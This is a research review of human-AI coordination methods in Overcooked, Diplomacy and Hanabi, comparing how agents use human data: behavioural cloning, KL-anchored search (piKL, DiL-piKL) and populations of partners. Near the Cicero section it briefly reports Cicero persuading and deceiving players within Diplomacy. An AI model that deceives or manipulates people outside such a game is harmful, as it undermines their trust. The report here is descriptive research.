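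Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in one-minute games. They used Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can spoil the dish. Two of the populations in the table do more than fictitious co-play to make the partners differ. The maximum entropy population is trained with a bonus for variety, and CoMeDi, the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, favors partners that score badly with each other.

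| Training partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi population | No | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Maximum entropy population | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA trained on the maximum entropy population | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Cloned human model | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA trained on human games | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
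| GAMMA trained on the maximum entropy population, steered by human games | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Training with the clone beat training with any of the three populations in Multi-strategy Counter, but in Counter Circuit the maximum entropy population did much better than the clone. The clone probably helped in Multi-strategy Counter because human games can contain strategies that self-play misses. The CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes, and neither did the co-play partners in Distant Tomato. In Counter Circuit there was less for the populations to miss, and Carroll and colleagues had already found that clones were poor models of people there. Human data therefore helped most when the artificial partners lacked a strategy that people use. Even then, GAMMA used no human data and scored slightly higher than the clone-trained agent by making better use of the maximum entropy population.

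Comparing the two GAMMA agents based on that population gives the most direct estimate of what human data add to a varied set of partners. The gain was 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in Multi-strategy Counter. If we treat the published margins of error as standard errors of independent averages, these gains are about 2.8 and 1.2 standard errors, so only the gain in Counter Circuit is clear. Liang and colleagues describe the steered agent as 60% and 43% better than the strongest baselines. In their table, however, its score was 20% higher than the maximum entropy agent's in Counter Circuit and 9% higher than the clone-trained agent's in Multi-strategy Counter, and the 9% difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

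Their clone-trained agent also beat fictitious co-play in both kitchens, reversing the earlier ranking. Each study ran the losing method at a smaller scale than its inventors had. Strouse and colleagues fitted their clones to about a third as much data as Carroll and colleagues used, and Liang and colleagues built their co-play population from 24 policies instead of 96. Population size may not be the main cause of the reversal, though, since Yu and colleagues found that 36 policies were enough in their own tests.

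Differences in software could matter just as much. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) notes that versions of Overcooked vary greatly in difficulty. Yu and colleagues' reimplementation of fictitious co-play scored about 94 with Carroll and colleagues' human models in Counter Circuit, where the best published score for any method had been about 55. Rankings of methods are therefore reliable only within a single study.

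More recent human studies use GAMMA as a baseline and make the task more demanding. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) extended games to four minutes to measure how well agents adapt to a partner during play. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) included teams of two people and one agent. But neither Yu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues had their participants play with an agent trained on human data, so their results do not show whether the newer kinds of variety have made such data unnecessary.

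## Diplomacy: self-play with and without an anchor to human moves

Work on the board game Diplomacy, most of it by one group at Meta, compares several uses of human data. Some agents trained without any human data, some started self-play from a cloned policy, one learned a best response to clones, and others were penalized throughout training for departing from human play. Unlike in Overcooked, the players are rivals as well as partners.

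### Alliances without messages

Seven players each control a European power on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A player starts with three or four units and wins outright by holding 18 centres. Each turn, all players write orders for their units at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. Units of equal strength block each other, so an attack on a defended province usually needs support.

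In the full game, players negotiate before they write their orders. No-press Diplomacy bans messages between players, so they can signal only through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit that does not need help.

If nobody reaches 18 centres, the game ends in a draw, and most of the studies below divide the points by a sum-of-squares rule. A player i with Cᵢ centres scores

Cᵢ² / Σⱼ Cⱼ².

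If five survivors hold 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, the leader scores 100/250, or 40%. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3% and the game is zero-sum. But with seven players, being zero-sum does not make equilibria interchangeable. Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game, because two neighbours can both gain by attacking a third, and either may later gain by attacking the other.

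Allies need conventions because a support counts only if it exactly matches the other unit's order. Suppose a French army in Burgundy supports a German move from Ruhr to Belgium. If Germany orders the Ruhr army to Holland instead, the support is wasted. Two allies who want to take a province also have to settle which of them attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works, just as driving on the left or the right does, but they won't take the province if both attack or both support.

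### Self-play without human data

A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with three units can combine orders in about 17,600 ways. A player with 15 units has more than 10²¹ combinations, too many for any program to consider them all.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses human play to narrow the choice of equilibrium. Its agent, SearchBot, starts with a policy trained to imitate human moves from 46,148 online games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. For each player, SearchBot takes the actions that are most likely under this policy, usually about five per unit, and looks for an equilibrium among them. It assumes that everyone will follow the policy from the next turn on.

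SearchBot finds the equilibrium by regret matching over several hundred or several thousand simulated rounds. In each round, every player picks an action and calculates how much more each alternative would have earned against the others' picks. An action's regret is the running total of these differences, and actions with larger positive regret become more likely in the next round.

In 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, SearchBot scored 26.6% ± 3.2% and ranked 17th of 901 players. (The ± figures for Diplomacy are one standard error.) Its search did not penalize departures from human play, but human data determined which actions it considered and how it predicted later play. This use of human data may also have helped separate searches agree. Gray and colleagues averaged the policies from two independent searches of the same position and found the result about as hard to exploit as either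 policy alone, which suggests the searches had found compatible equilibria for that turn.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human data. DORA uses self-play to train one network that proposes actions and another that estimates how good a position is for each player. On every turn, it uses regret matching to approximate an equilibrium among the proposed actions, and the networks then learn from the result. An untrained network would never propose some good actions, so DORA also makes small random changes to promising actions and adds any variant that does clearly better against the current equilibrium.

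They first tested this in a two-player zero-sum version, France against Austria. Five leading players of that version, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against DORA, which had trained without any human games. DORA won 87% of the points, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. It beat these players even though it had not found an exact equilibrium. An agent trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of their games.

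In the seven-player game, an agent's results depended on which other agents were playing. The table shows the average score of one agent playing with six copies of another. The third agent started self-play from a human policy.

| One agent | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs | With six human-initialised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

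One DORA playing against six SearchBots scored below 14.3%, and so did one SearchBot playing against six DORAs. If either agent were simply stronger, it should have done well alone against six copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA plays well within an equilibrium very different from human play, and call this the first strong evidence of multiple equilibria in Diplomacy.

A second DORA agent, trained from a different random seed, supports this reading. One copy of the first agent scored 7.5% among six copies of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% among six copies of the first. The two runs used the same method and amount of training, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain why both agents did badly as outsiders.

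Unfamiliar positions could explain part of DORA's weakness among other agents, as Gessler and colleagues found for agents in Overcooked. DORA runs a new search each turn, but the search relies on proposals and values learned in games among its own copies. Six agents with a different style will lead it into positions where those proposals and values may be wrong. Regret matching also isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with seven players, so "equilibrium" is an interpretation of the scores. Under either explanation, the practical problem is that self-play produced agents that were strong among themselves but weak with other agents.

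### Starting from human play is not enough

A simple remedy is to train a model to imitate people, then improve it through self-play. This was enough in the matching game, but Diplomacy is more like the Stag Hunt, where the payoffs can lead players away from their initial strategies.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two agents whose networks started from human games. The first updated everything during self-play. The second kept the cloned policy as the source of candidate actions in all its training games, so its practice stayed closer to moves that people consider. They tested both at several points in training, each time as one agent among six SearchBots:

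| Training updates | All networks updated | Proposals in training games fixed to the clone |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | – | 36.3% ± 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 20.5% ± 2.0% | 34.3% ± 2.3% |
| 300,000 | 18.6% ± 2.0% | 28.4% ± 2.3% |

Both beat DORA's 11.0%, so the starting point helped. Holding the proposals fixed helped much more, but even then, further self-play made the agent worse at playing with human-like agents. Its score fell about 8 points between 50,000 and 300,000 updates, or 2.4 standard errors of the difference. Against six copies of an older cloned agent, it fell from 45.6% to 35.9% over the same period.

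The likely reason is that human play is not an exact equilibrium. Suppose people guard a border province lightly because neighbours rarely attack it. In self-play, agents will learn to attack it, and then to guard it with units that are needed elsewhere. Each change is a reasonable response to the previous one, but together they move the agents away from how people play. The starting policy affects where the agents end up, but nothing in self-play moves them back towards human play.

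Measurements of the agents' moves support the same conclusion. Jacob and colleagues tested how often several agents' most likely order for a unit matched the one a human had given. DORA matched 29.1% of human orders, and the human-initialised agent with fixed proposals, the better of the two above, matched only 37.8%. As a rough comparison, the clone behind SearchBot predicted 62.9% of orders in its own test. If the human-initialised agent started at about that level, it lost roughly 40% of its accuracy during training.

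### Search with an anchor

The method that Jacob and colleagues developed for this problem, piKL-hedge, puts the human policy into the objective of the search itself. The same kind of penalty had appeared in AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, but there its purpose was to help exploration and preserve a variety of strategies. In piKL-hedge, the purpose is to predict and resemble people. On each turn, the agent works as follows:

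1. The cloned policy supplies up to 30 likely actions for each of the seven players. It also serves as the anchor τ, which gives every candidate a probability.
2. In round t of the search, each player picks an action at random from their current policy.
3. Each player i then computes what every candidate a would have earned against the actions the other six just picked, and adds it to a running total, Vᵢ(a). The earnings are estimates from a network trained on human games.
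4. Each player updates their policy from these totals and the anchor, and the next round begins.
5. When the search ends, the agent plays an action drawn from its average policy over all rounds.

The policy in round t is

πᵢᵗ(a) ∝ exp[(ηVᵢ(a) + tλη log τᵢ(a)) / (1 + tλη)],

where Vᵢ(a) is the total up to the previous round and η is a learning rate. Without the anchor (λ = 0), this is an older method called hedge. Hedge is usually written with regrets in place of totals, but the two differ by the same amount for every action, so the probabilities are identical.

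In the first round, all the totals are zero, and the policy is a flattened version of the anchor. As t grows, the 1 in the denominator matters less, and the formula approaches τᵢ(a) exp(ūᵢ(a)/λ), where ūᵢ(a) is the average earnings of action a so far. This is the penalised best response from the games with known equilibria, calculated against the other players' average behaviour.

For example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1, people choose action A 60% of the time and action B 5% of the time, and B's expected score is 0.05 higher than A's. With λ = 0.1, the odds of B relative to A are (0.05/0.60) × exp(0.05/0.1), or 0.14, so the player still chooses A about seven times as often as B. With λ = 0.01, B is about 12 times as likely as A. With λ = 0.001, the player practically always chooses B.

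Jacob and colleagues' first theorem, mentioned earlier, limits how far the result can move from the anchor. After T rounds,

KL(π̄ᵢ‖τᵢ) ≤ (1/λ)(Rᵢ/T + Dᵢ),

where π̄ᵢ is player i's average policy, Rᵢ is the player's total regret and Dᵢ bounds the possible rewards. Regret per round shrinks toward zero in a long search, which leaves the limit Dᵢ/λ discussed earlier. At λ = 0.1 this limit is 10. A player who always chose something that people do once in 100 turns would have a divergence of only 4.6, so the theorem does not explain why the method predicts people well at that setting.

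Their second theorem, an approximate Nash guarantee, shows that neither player in a two-player zero-sum game can gain more by deviating than the larger of λ₁β₁ and λ₂β₂, where β₁ and β₂ are player-specific constants.

At an equilibrium of the penalised game, no player can improve their penalised score by switching to an action a with certainty. The switch carries a penalty of λ log(1/τ(a)), so its gain in the original game can't exceed that amount. For an action that people choose 1% of the time, the limit is 0.46 of the game's total points at λ = 0.1 and 0.005 at λ = 0.001.

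This argument holds for any number of players, but it assumes that they have reached a penalised equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, averaging the policies of players with low regret is enough to reach one. With seven players, as in Diplomacy, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition in which the players' choices may depend on each other in ways that independent choices could not reproduce. The evidence for piKL-hedge in Diplomacy therefore has to come from experiments.

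### Predicting people and beating them

Jacob and colleagues tested how accurately each agent predicted players' orders in 226 human games that the clone had not seen. To measure strength, they had one agent play against six copies of the clone, for 700 games per setting. At λ = 0.1, piKL-hedge predicted human orders as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately.

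The second result is more surprising, because we might expect a penalty on the agent's choices to lower its score. The explanation is that the search also applies the penalty to the other six players. Without the penalty, the agent prepares for opponents who have worked out the equilibrium of the current turn, which the clones have not done.

The advantage was smaller in games with players drawn at random from eight different agents. In those games, piKL-hedge at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% ± 0.7%, and an agent that searched by regret matching, with no penalty, averaged 31.3% ± 0.7%. Most of the strength in that test therefore came from search and better networks, and the small difference between the two agents may reflect their different search algorithms as well as the anchor.

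Search with an anchor can also predict people better than cloning does. In chess, it raised the accuracy of a model of strong club players from 53.2% to 54.3%, and in Go it raised the accuracy of a model of professionals from 57.8% to 58.5%. The gain in chess was larger for stronger players, probably because they calculate further ahead and a clone that doesn't calculate misses some of what they see. In Diplomacy, piKL-hedge matched the clone but did not clearly beat it.

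### One λ for other people, another for the agent

With a large λ, the agent predicts other people well but copies their mistakes, while with a small λ it is strong but expects everyone else to be equally strong. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) separates predicting others from choosing strong moves by replacing the fixed λ with a probability distribution. In its method, DiL-piKL, each player draws a new λ from this distribution in every round of the search.

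The distribution can be understood as a population of player types. Types with a high λ play much like the clone, and types with a low λ look harder for the best move. No player knows another player's type. The agent includes itself in this population while it searches, because the people it meets don't know its type and will presumably expect it to play like a person. Once the search has predicted everyone's behaviour this way, the agent chooses its own action with a low λ.

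The two settings can reproduce several familiar methods as extreme cases:

| λ that the agent assumes for the population | λ that the agent uses for its own move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Behavioural cloning |
| Very high | Very low | Best response to the clone |
| Very low | Very low | Equilibrium without human data in the objective |

piKL-hedge uses the same λ for every player, so varying it moves the agent between cloning human play and playing an equilibrium. Setting the agent's λ separately from the other players' also allows it to approach a best response to human-like players, which is what Carroll and colleagues trained in Overcooked.

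A pure best response can rely on mistakes that clones make and people don't. Gray and colleagues had tested an agent that treats the other players as clones and picks the best reply for the current turn. It scored 69.3% among six clones, compared with SearchBot's 52.7%. But it scored only 11.1% among six SearchBots, while one SearchBot scored 17.2% among six of these agents. DiL-piKL limits its reliance on the clone by assuming that most players will notice and avoid serious mistakes.

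It still allows for some mistakes, more than a single small λ would. Suppose people choose two moves equally often, but one of them lowers the final score by 30 percentage points. The search gives the worse move a probability of about 10⁻¹³ at λ = 0.01 and 4.7% at λ = 0.1. The distribution that Bakhtin and colleagues used in play gives equal weight to λ = 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so the probability is about 1.2%. The agent chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001. On the first turn, it uses larger values for both the distribution and its own move, so that its openings vary and look more like human ones.

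They prove that each player type has low regret with respect to its own penalised payoff, whatever the others do. As before, the proof that the policies themselves converge covers only two-player zero-sum games.

### Building self-play on the anchored search

Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent with this search by replacing regret matching with DiL-piKL in DORA's training procedure. The networks are first trained on human games. Then, on each turn of a practice game, the search computes policies for all seven players with the penalty included. The value network learns to predict how the game will go if everyone keeps playing this way, and the proposal network learns to suggest the actions the search chose.

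The players in the practice games also draw their λ at random, so the networks see positions that arise from both human-like and stronger moves. The cloned anchor and the distribution over λ stay fixed throughout training. The refinement step that Leal studied instead resets the anchor to the players' current policy, which can make a loss of human conventions permanent.

The resulting agent, Diplodocus, has two versions. Diplodocus-Low trained with players whose λ was 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High trained with players whose λ was 0.01 or 0.1. Both use the same search settings in play, so they differ only in what their networks learned.

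Most of the improvement came from this training. Compared with search without a penalty, adding DiL-piKL made little difference to networks that had learned only from human games, but gave a large gain to networks that had trained with it. A value network cloned from human games learns how positions turn out when ordinary players finish them, blunders included, so it misjudges positions where one careless order decides the game, such as a defensive line that holds only if every unit gets the right orders. Unanchored self-play has the opposite problem because it learns how positions turn out among agents that follow its own conventions.

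Bakhtin and colleagues also used about 630 human games to test how well the agents predicted human moves over the course of training. DORA and the human-initialised agent without an anchor moved further from human play as training continued. Diplodocus-High kept predicting human moves well while its score against six human-like search agents rose considerably.

### A tournament with 62 people

Bakhtin and colleagues then organised a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts, recruited from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. Each game had six people and one agent, and four agents played 50 games each. Everyone was anonymous. The people knew that one of the seven players was an agent but not which one, so they could not gang up on it. They had five minutes per turn. The organisers paid them by the hour rather than offering prizes, which might have encouraged collusion.

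The table also includes the agents' scores from an earlier test in which all seven players came from a pool of agents. Ranks are by Elo rating among the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Human data in training | Score in the pool of agents | Score with people | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Starting point and fixed anchor | 28% ± 1% | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
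| Diplodocus-Low | Starting point and fixed anchor | 29% ± 1% | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Starting point, and clones as the other players | 18% ± 1% | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| Human-initialised, fixed proposals | Starting point and candidate moves | 20% ± 1% | Not tested | – |
| Human-initialised | Starting point only | 15% ± 1% | Not tested | – |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 1% | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. The highest-rated human ranked second and averaged 25% ± 6% over 13 games. One person averaged 35% in two games, and another scored 29% in their only game.

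Diplodocus-High's clearest lead was over DORA, which it outscored by 14 percentage points, or 2.8 standard errors of the difference. DORA still scored 13%, close to what an average player would get, probably because its tactical skill made up for much of what it lost by wrongly predicting how people would play.

The comparison with BRBot, the trained best response to clones, is much less certain. Diplodocus-High led it by 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament alone neither clearly separates the two agents nor proves that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. As further evidence, they cite the 10-point gap between the two when they played in the pool of agents. But five of the pool's eight agents used DiL-piKL, so Diplodocus was playing mostly with agents built on the same assumptions. The contractor running the tournament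 also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early.

The tournament included no agent that was only initialised from human play, so the evidence that continued anchoring is better comes from games among agents and from predictions of human moves. The differences are large in both.

SearchBot's results also complicate the case for a penalty, because it scored 26.6% on webDiplomacy without one. That is about the same as Diplodocus scored in the tournament, though the two played different people under different time limits. SearchBot did much worse against other agents, scoring 7% in the pool. Restricting search to moves that people consider may be enough to do well with ordinary players, and the penalty may matter more when an agent improves further through self-play.

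### What experts noticed

Three Diplomacy experts reviewed tournament games by four agents without knowing which agent had played. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low very weak while the other two thought it very strong. These disagreements are not surprising, since each expert saw only seven games per agent and no two experts saw the same game.

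Their comments on the other agents are more informative because they describe how a mismatch affects play. DORA made sensible offers of support but misjudged how people would respond. In one game as Turkey, it kept expecting Russia not to attack. It also attacked several neighbours at once without anticipating that they would turn against it. One expert thought it failed to account for vindictiveness. Holding a grudge gains nothing in games among copies of DORA, so self-play had given it no reason to expect grudges.

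BRBot's problem was instead that it signalled friendship to everyone, often with supports that made no sense, and attacked when it saw an opportunity. An expert remarked that offering to work with every player is the same as offering nothing. This may have worked on clones, which respond to each signal roughly as people do on average, but without any lasting assessment of the sender.

Diplodocus-High also had weaknesses in cooperation. If its preferred ally refused, it often kept proposing the same alliance instead of looking for another. The anchor helps it predict what people usually do in a position, but it still has to work out what the players in the current game are doing.

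### Cicero: an anchor that depends on messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) presents Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game, in which players exchange private messages. Its anchor, a policy cloned from human games, predicts moves from the conversation as well as the board. If England and France have just agreed to attack Germany, the anchor assigns those attacks a higher probability.

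Following this policy alone would be dangerous. In human games, a player who writes that a neighbour has agreed to leave Paris is often right, so a clone playing the neighbour learns to leave Paris when someone writes this, even if it never agreed to. Cicero therefore runs a search based on piKL, which starts from the actions the messages suggest and departs from them when a different action has a high enough expected value. The search also covers the other players, so Cicero can predict that someone will break a promise if they would benefit from breaking it. Cicero then gives the planned moves to a language model, which writes messages to match.

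The anchor is more important here than in no-press Diplomacy, because nothing in self-play from scratch would lead agents to use English. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. No version without the anchor played in the league, so the result doesn't show how much the anchor contributed.

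In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) re-examined Cicero over about two dozen new games and more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero again consistently outplayed people, but it was worse than they were at persuading and deceiving others. The researchers attribute its success more to strategy than to communication.

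## Hanabi: playing with strangers and with experts

All players in Hanabi share one score, so when one player misreads a hint, everyone loses. In Diplomacy, an agent that misreads people can still win points through good tactics.

### How hints acquire their meanings

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players try to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5, and each card they add scores a point, so the maximum is 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only their partner can see. On each turn a player does one of three things:

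- Play a card. If it doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which gives the team back a hint token.
- Spend a hint token to name a colour or a rank and point out every card in the partner's hand that has it.

The team starts with eight tokens and gains another when it completes a stack. When the deck runs out, each player has one more turn. Losing all three lives ends the game with a score of zero, although some studies let the team keep its points.

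Hints are scarce in Hanabi. A pair can make at most 42 plays and discards before the game ends. A perfect score takes 25 plays, which leaves 17 discards and enough tokens for about 29 hints. Players would need 50 facts to know both the colour and the rank of 25 cards, and they also need hints to stop each other from discarding valuable cards. One hint can cover several cards, but people still act on much less than full knowledge. In the two-player games behind the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, players knew an average of 0.88 facts out of two about each card they played.

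Suppose your partner opens the game by pointing to one of your cards and saying "blue". Three of the ten blue cards are 1s, so if you see no other blue cards, the hint taken literally means the card has a 30% chance of being playable. If you and your partner both treat a colour hint as an instruction to play, you can play it with confidence.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much players rely on such meanings in *The Convention Gap*. For every card someone played, they calculated the exact probability that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. In 425 games from hanab.live, a site popular with serious players, people's plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than these probabilities predicted. The card that looked safest on a literal reading would have failed 15.6% of the time, while the cards people chose failed 5.3% of the time. This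 gap shows that the choice of hints conveyed more than their literal content. It does not prove that the players shared a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce this gap.

The hanab.live community publishes and teaches its conventions, known as the H-Group conventions. In a "finesse", for example, a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different one. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) found 193 cases in which a person responded to a colour hint by immediately playing a card they had never received a hint about. Based on the literal information in the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The blogger vEnhance, whose win rate rose sharply after learning the basic conventions, reports that careful players can get a perfect score in the standard game more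 than half the time.

People also take such risks with agents that give them less reason to. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games from an older experiment with three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose hints to prompt particular actions from the person, and the third, called Outer, did not. People played cards with a similar literal risk with all three, between 38% and 41%, but 14.4% of these plays failed with the best agent and 34.4% failed with Outer. Giving only literal hints is therefore not a safe default for an agent that plays with people.

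### piKL3: three corrections to a cloned policy

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adapts the anchored search from Diplomacy to this problem. Its agent, piKL3, uses human data in three stages, each meant to correct a different error.

They started with about 240,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena, a general site for online board games, and did not filter them by skill. The training games averaged 15.88 points. A policy cloned from these games predicted 63.63% of moves in unseen games and scored 19.72 ± 0.10 when paired with itself (± figures in this section are standard errors). The clone outscored the people it copied partly because it always made its most likely move.

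**A human model with several skill levels.** A clone of a mixed population plays at a middling level and misses some of what strong players calculate, so an agent that practises only with the clone cannot learn to respond to strong players. Hu and colleagues therefore had simulated players improve on the clone through search, with a KL penalty for departing from it. They drew each player's penalty weight, λ, from a distribution centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10. These values are much larger than in Diplomacy because λ is measured in the same units as the payoff, and Hanabi is scored out of 25. At λ = 1, a move that people choose a tenth as often as another must be worth 2.3 points more to be equally attractive, and at λ = 10 it must be worth 23 points more.

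They generated 250,000 games this way, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours, and trained a new network to imitate the play in those games. The network takes λ as an input, so it can stand in for players of different strengths. Playing with itself, it scored 21.81 at λ = 10 and 22.66 at λ = 1.

**A best response that stays close to human play.** As in Overcooked, an agent trained with a fixed model can learn to exploit its errors, with moves that would confuse real people. Hu and colleagues reduce this risk by adding the original clone's preferences to the agent's choices. After history τ, the agent takes the action that maximises

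Q(τ, a) + λ log π_BC(a | τ),

where Q is its estimate of future reward and π_BC is the cloned policy. The agent uses this rule in training as well as in play, as instructRL later did with a language model in place of the clone. Here λ is only 0.1, so a move that people choose a tenth as often needs to be worth just 0.23 points more. The clone mainly settles close decisions.

As a baseline, they trained a best response to the original clone with no penalty. It scored 23.19 ± 0.03 with the clone, which they thought was suspiciously high for such a weak partner. The piKL3 best response scored between 22.99 and 23.34 with the stronger human model. But a good agent can also make up for a weak partner, so the score alone doesn't prove the baseline exploited the clone's quirks.

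**Search during play.** Real partners will sometimes lead the agent into positions unlike any it met in training, where its network may choose a terrible move. Simulating a few steps ahead is often enough to expose such a mistake. Before each move, piKL3 uses another network to guess which cards it might be holding, then simulates 5,000 continuations in which its partner follows the human model. The search is anchored to the trained best response rather than to the clone. With λ = 2, a move that is a tenth as likely as another under the best response has to gain 4.6 more points, so the search overrules the trained policy only when the expected gain is large.

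### Trials with strangers and with experts

Hu and colleagues first tested how well the agents played with strangers. They recruited 56 testers through Reddit, BoardGameArena, Twitter, Facebook and Hanabi groups on Discord. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with the baseline and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order was random, the players were anonymous, and the agents waited before moving so that their speed wouldn't identify them. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

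| Testers' own description of their skill | With human experts | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomer (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginner (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Expert (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

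Both agents averaged higher scores than the human experts, and the difference between the two agents was not significant. Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperforms experts at playing with strangers, but report no significance test for that comparison. If we treat the averages as independent, piKL3's lead of 2.64 points is about 1.4 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. A test that compared each tester's own three games might give a clearer answer.

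Expert testers did best with human experts. Two experts can rely on the conventions that their community discusses and teaches, and few of the games on BoardGameArena came from such players. The agents' problem with experts may have been occasional serious misunderstandings rather than a steady loss of points. The standard errors are consistent with the expert testers losing all their lives in two of their 14 games with piKL3, three with the baseline, and none with a human expert. If so, the other 12 games with piKL3 averaged 22.5.

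Hu and colleagues expected piKL3's better human model and its search to matter most with strong partners, so their second trial used only experts. Each expert played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents, knew which agent they were playing with, and earned $0.60 per point.

| | Games | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the baseline | 111 | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.5% ± 4.0% |
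| With piKL3 | 113 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 31.9% ± 4.4% |

piKL3's lead had p = 0.097 on score and p = 0.058 on perfect games. Judging by the standard errors, these are one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. The result points in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence that the three stages improve on an ordinary best response to a clone. Hu and colleagues could not afford to test the stages separately, so the trials also don't show which of them helped.

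### Choosing conventions without human data

*Other-play*, introduced in the 2020 study that tested Hanabi agents in cross-play, removes one source of arbitrary conventions. Where ordinary self-play maximises J(π, π), other-play maximises

E_φ[J(π, φ(π))],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so there are 5! = 120 such relabellings. Suppose an agent starts using red hints to mean "discard your first card". In other-play its partner has the same policy with shuffled colours, and will see red as red only a fifth of the time. The signal usually fails, so the agents don't learn it. A rule that any colour hint means "play this card" still works, because shuffling turns colours into other colours.

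The designer has to specify which relabellings other-play uses, and the method can discard only conventions that a relabelling would break. It cannot select between using colour hints for "play" and rank hints for "save" or the reverse, because no relabelling turns colours into ranks. In the 2020 study, other-play agents scored higher with human partners than ordinary self-play agents did. Those scores are not comparable with piKL3's, because the teams kept their points after losing all their lives and the players came from a different population.

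*Off-belief learning* instead controls how agents interpret each other's past actions. In ordinary self-play, if an agent happens to hint at playable cards a little more often, its partner learns to play the hinted cards. The agent then has a stronger reason to keep hinting that way, and an accidental habit becomes a convention. To interrupt this cycle, off-belief learning replaces the hidden cards after each hint with a new set, drawn as if the partner had followed some fixed policy π₀. It then simulates the rest of the game with the policy it is training.

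At level 1, π₀ is completely random. A hint from a random player carries almost no information beyond its literal content, so the agent learns to play without conventions. At level 2, π₀ is the level-1 policy. If level-1 agents often hint at cards that are useful soon, a level-2 agent can learn to treat a hint as a sign that the card is useful. Each later level likewise uses the previous level's policy as π₀. Separate training runs should arrive at similar conventions because they all start from the same random policy rather than from their own accidental habits.

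The growing gap between the literal failure probability and the actual failure rate shows these conventions developing. Fukushima and colleagues found that the cards level-1 agents played had a literal failure probability of 7.8%, and the actual failure rate was 1.6 percentage points lower. By level 5, the literal failure probability was 24.1%, but only about 2.4% of the cards failed. According to Fukushima and Puphal, three quarters of the level-5 gap comes from cards that agents play immediately after a colour hint. These plays have a literal failure probability of 41.1% but fail 0.8% of the time. Without any human data, the agents have learned to use colour hints in the same way that experienced people favour. When Fukushima and Puphal forbade level-5 agents to play cards based only on a colour hint, the average score fell by 5.77 points.

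The agents did not learn everything that people do. On hanab.live, people made 2.64% of their plays just after a colour hint about a different card, compared with 0.28% for level-5 agents. Higher levels did not close the gap. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that an agent that interprets each hint as coming from a fixed earlier policy may be unable to learn that a hint about one card refers to another.

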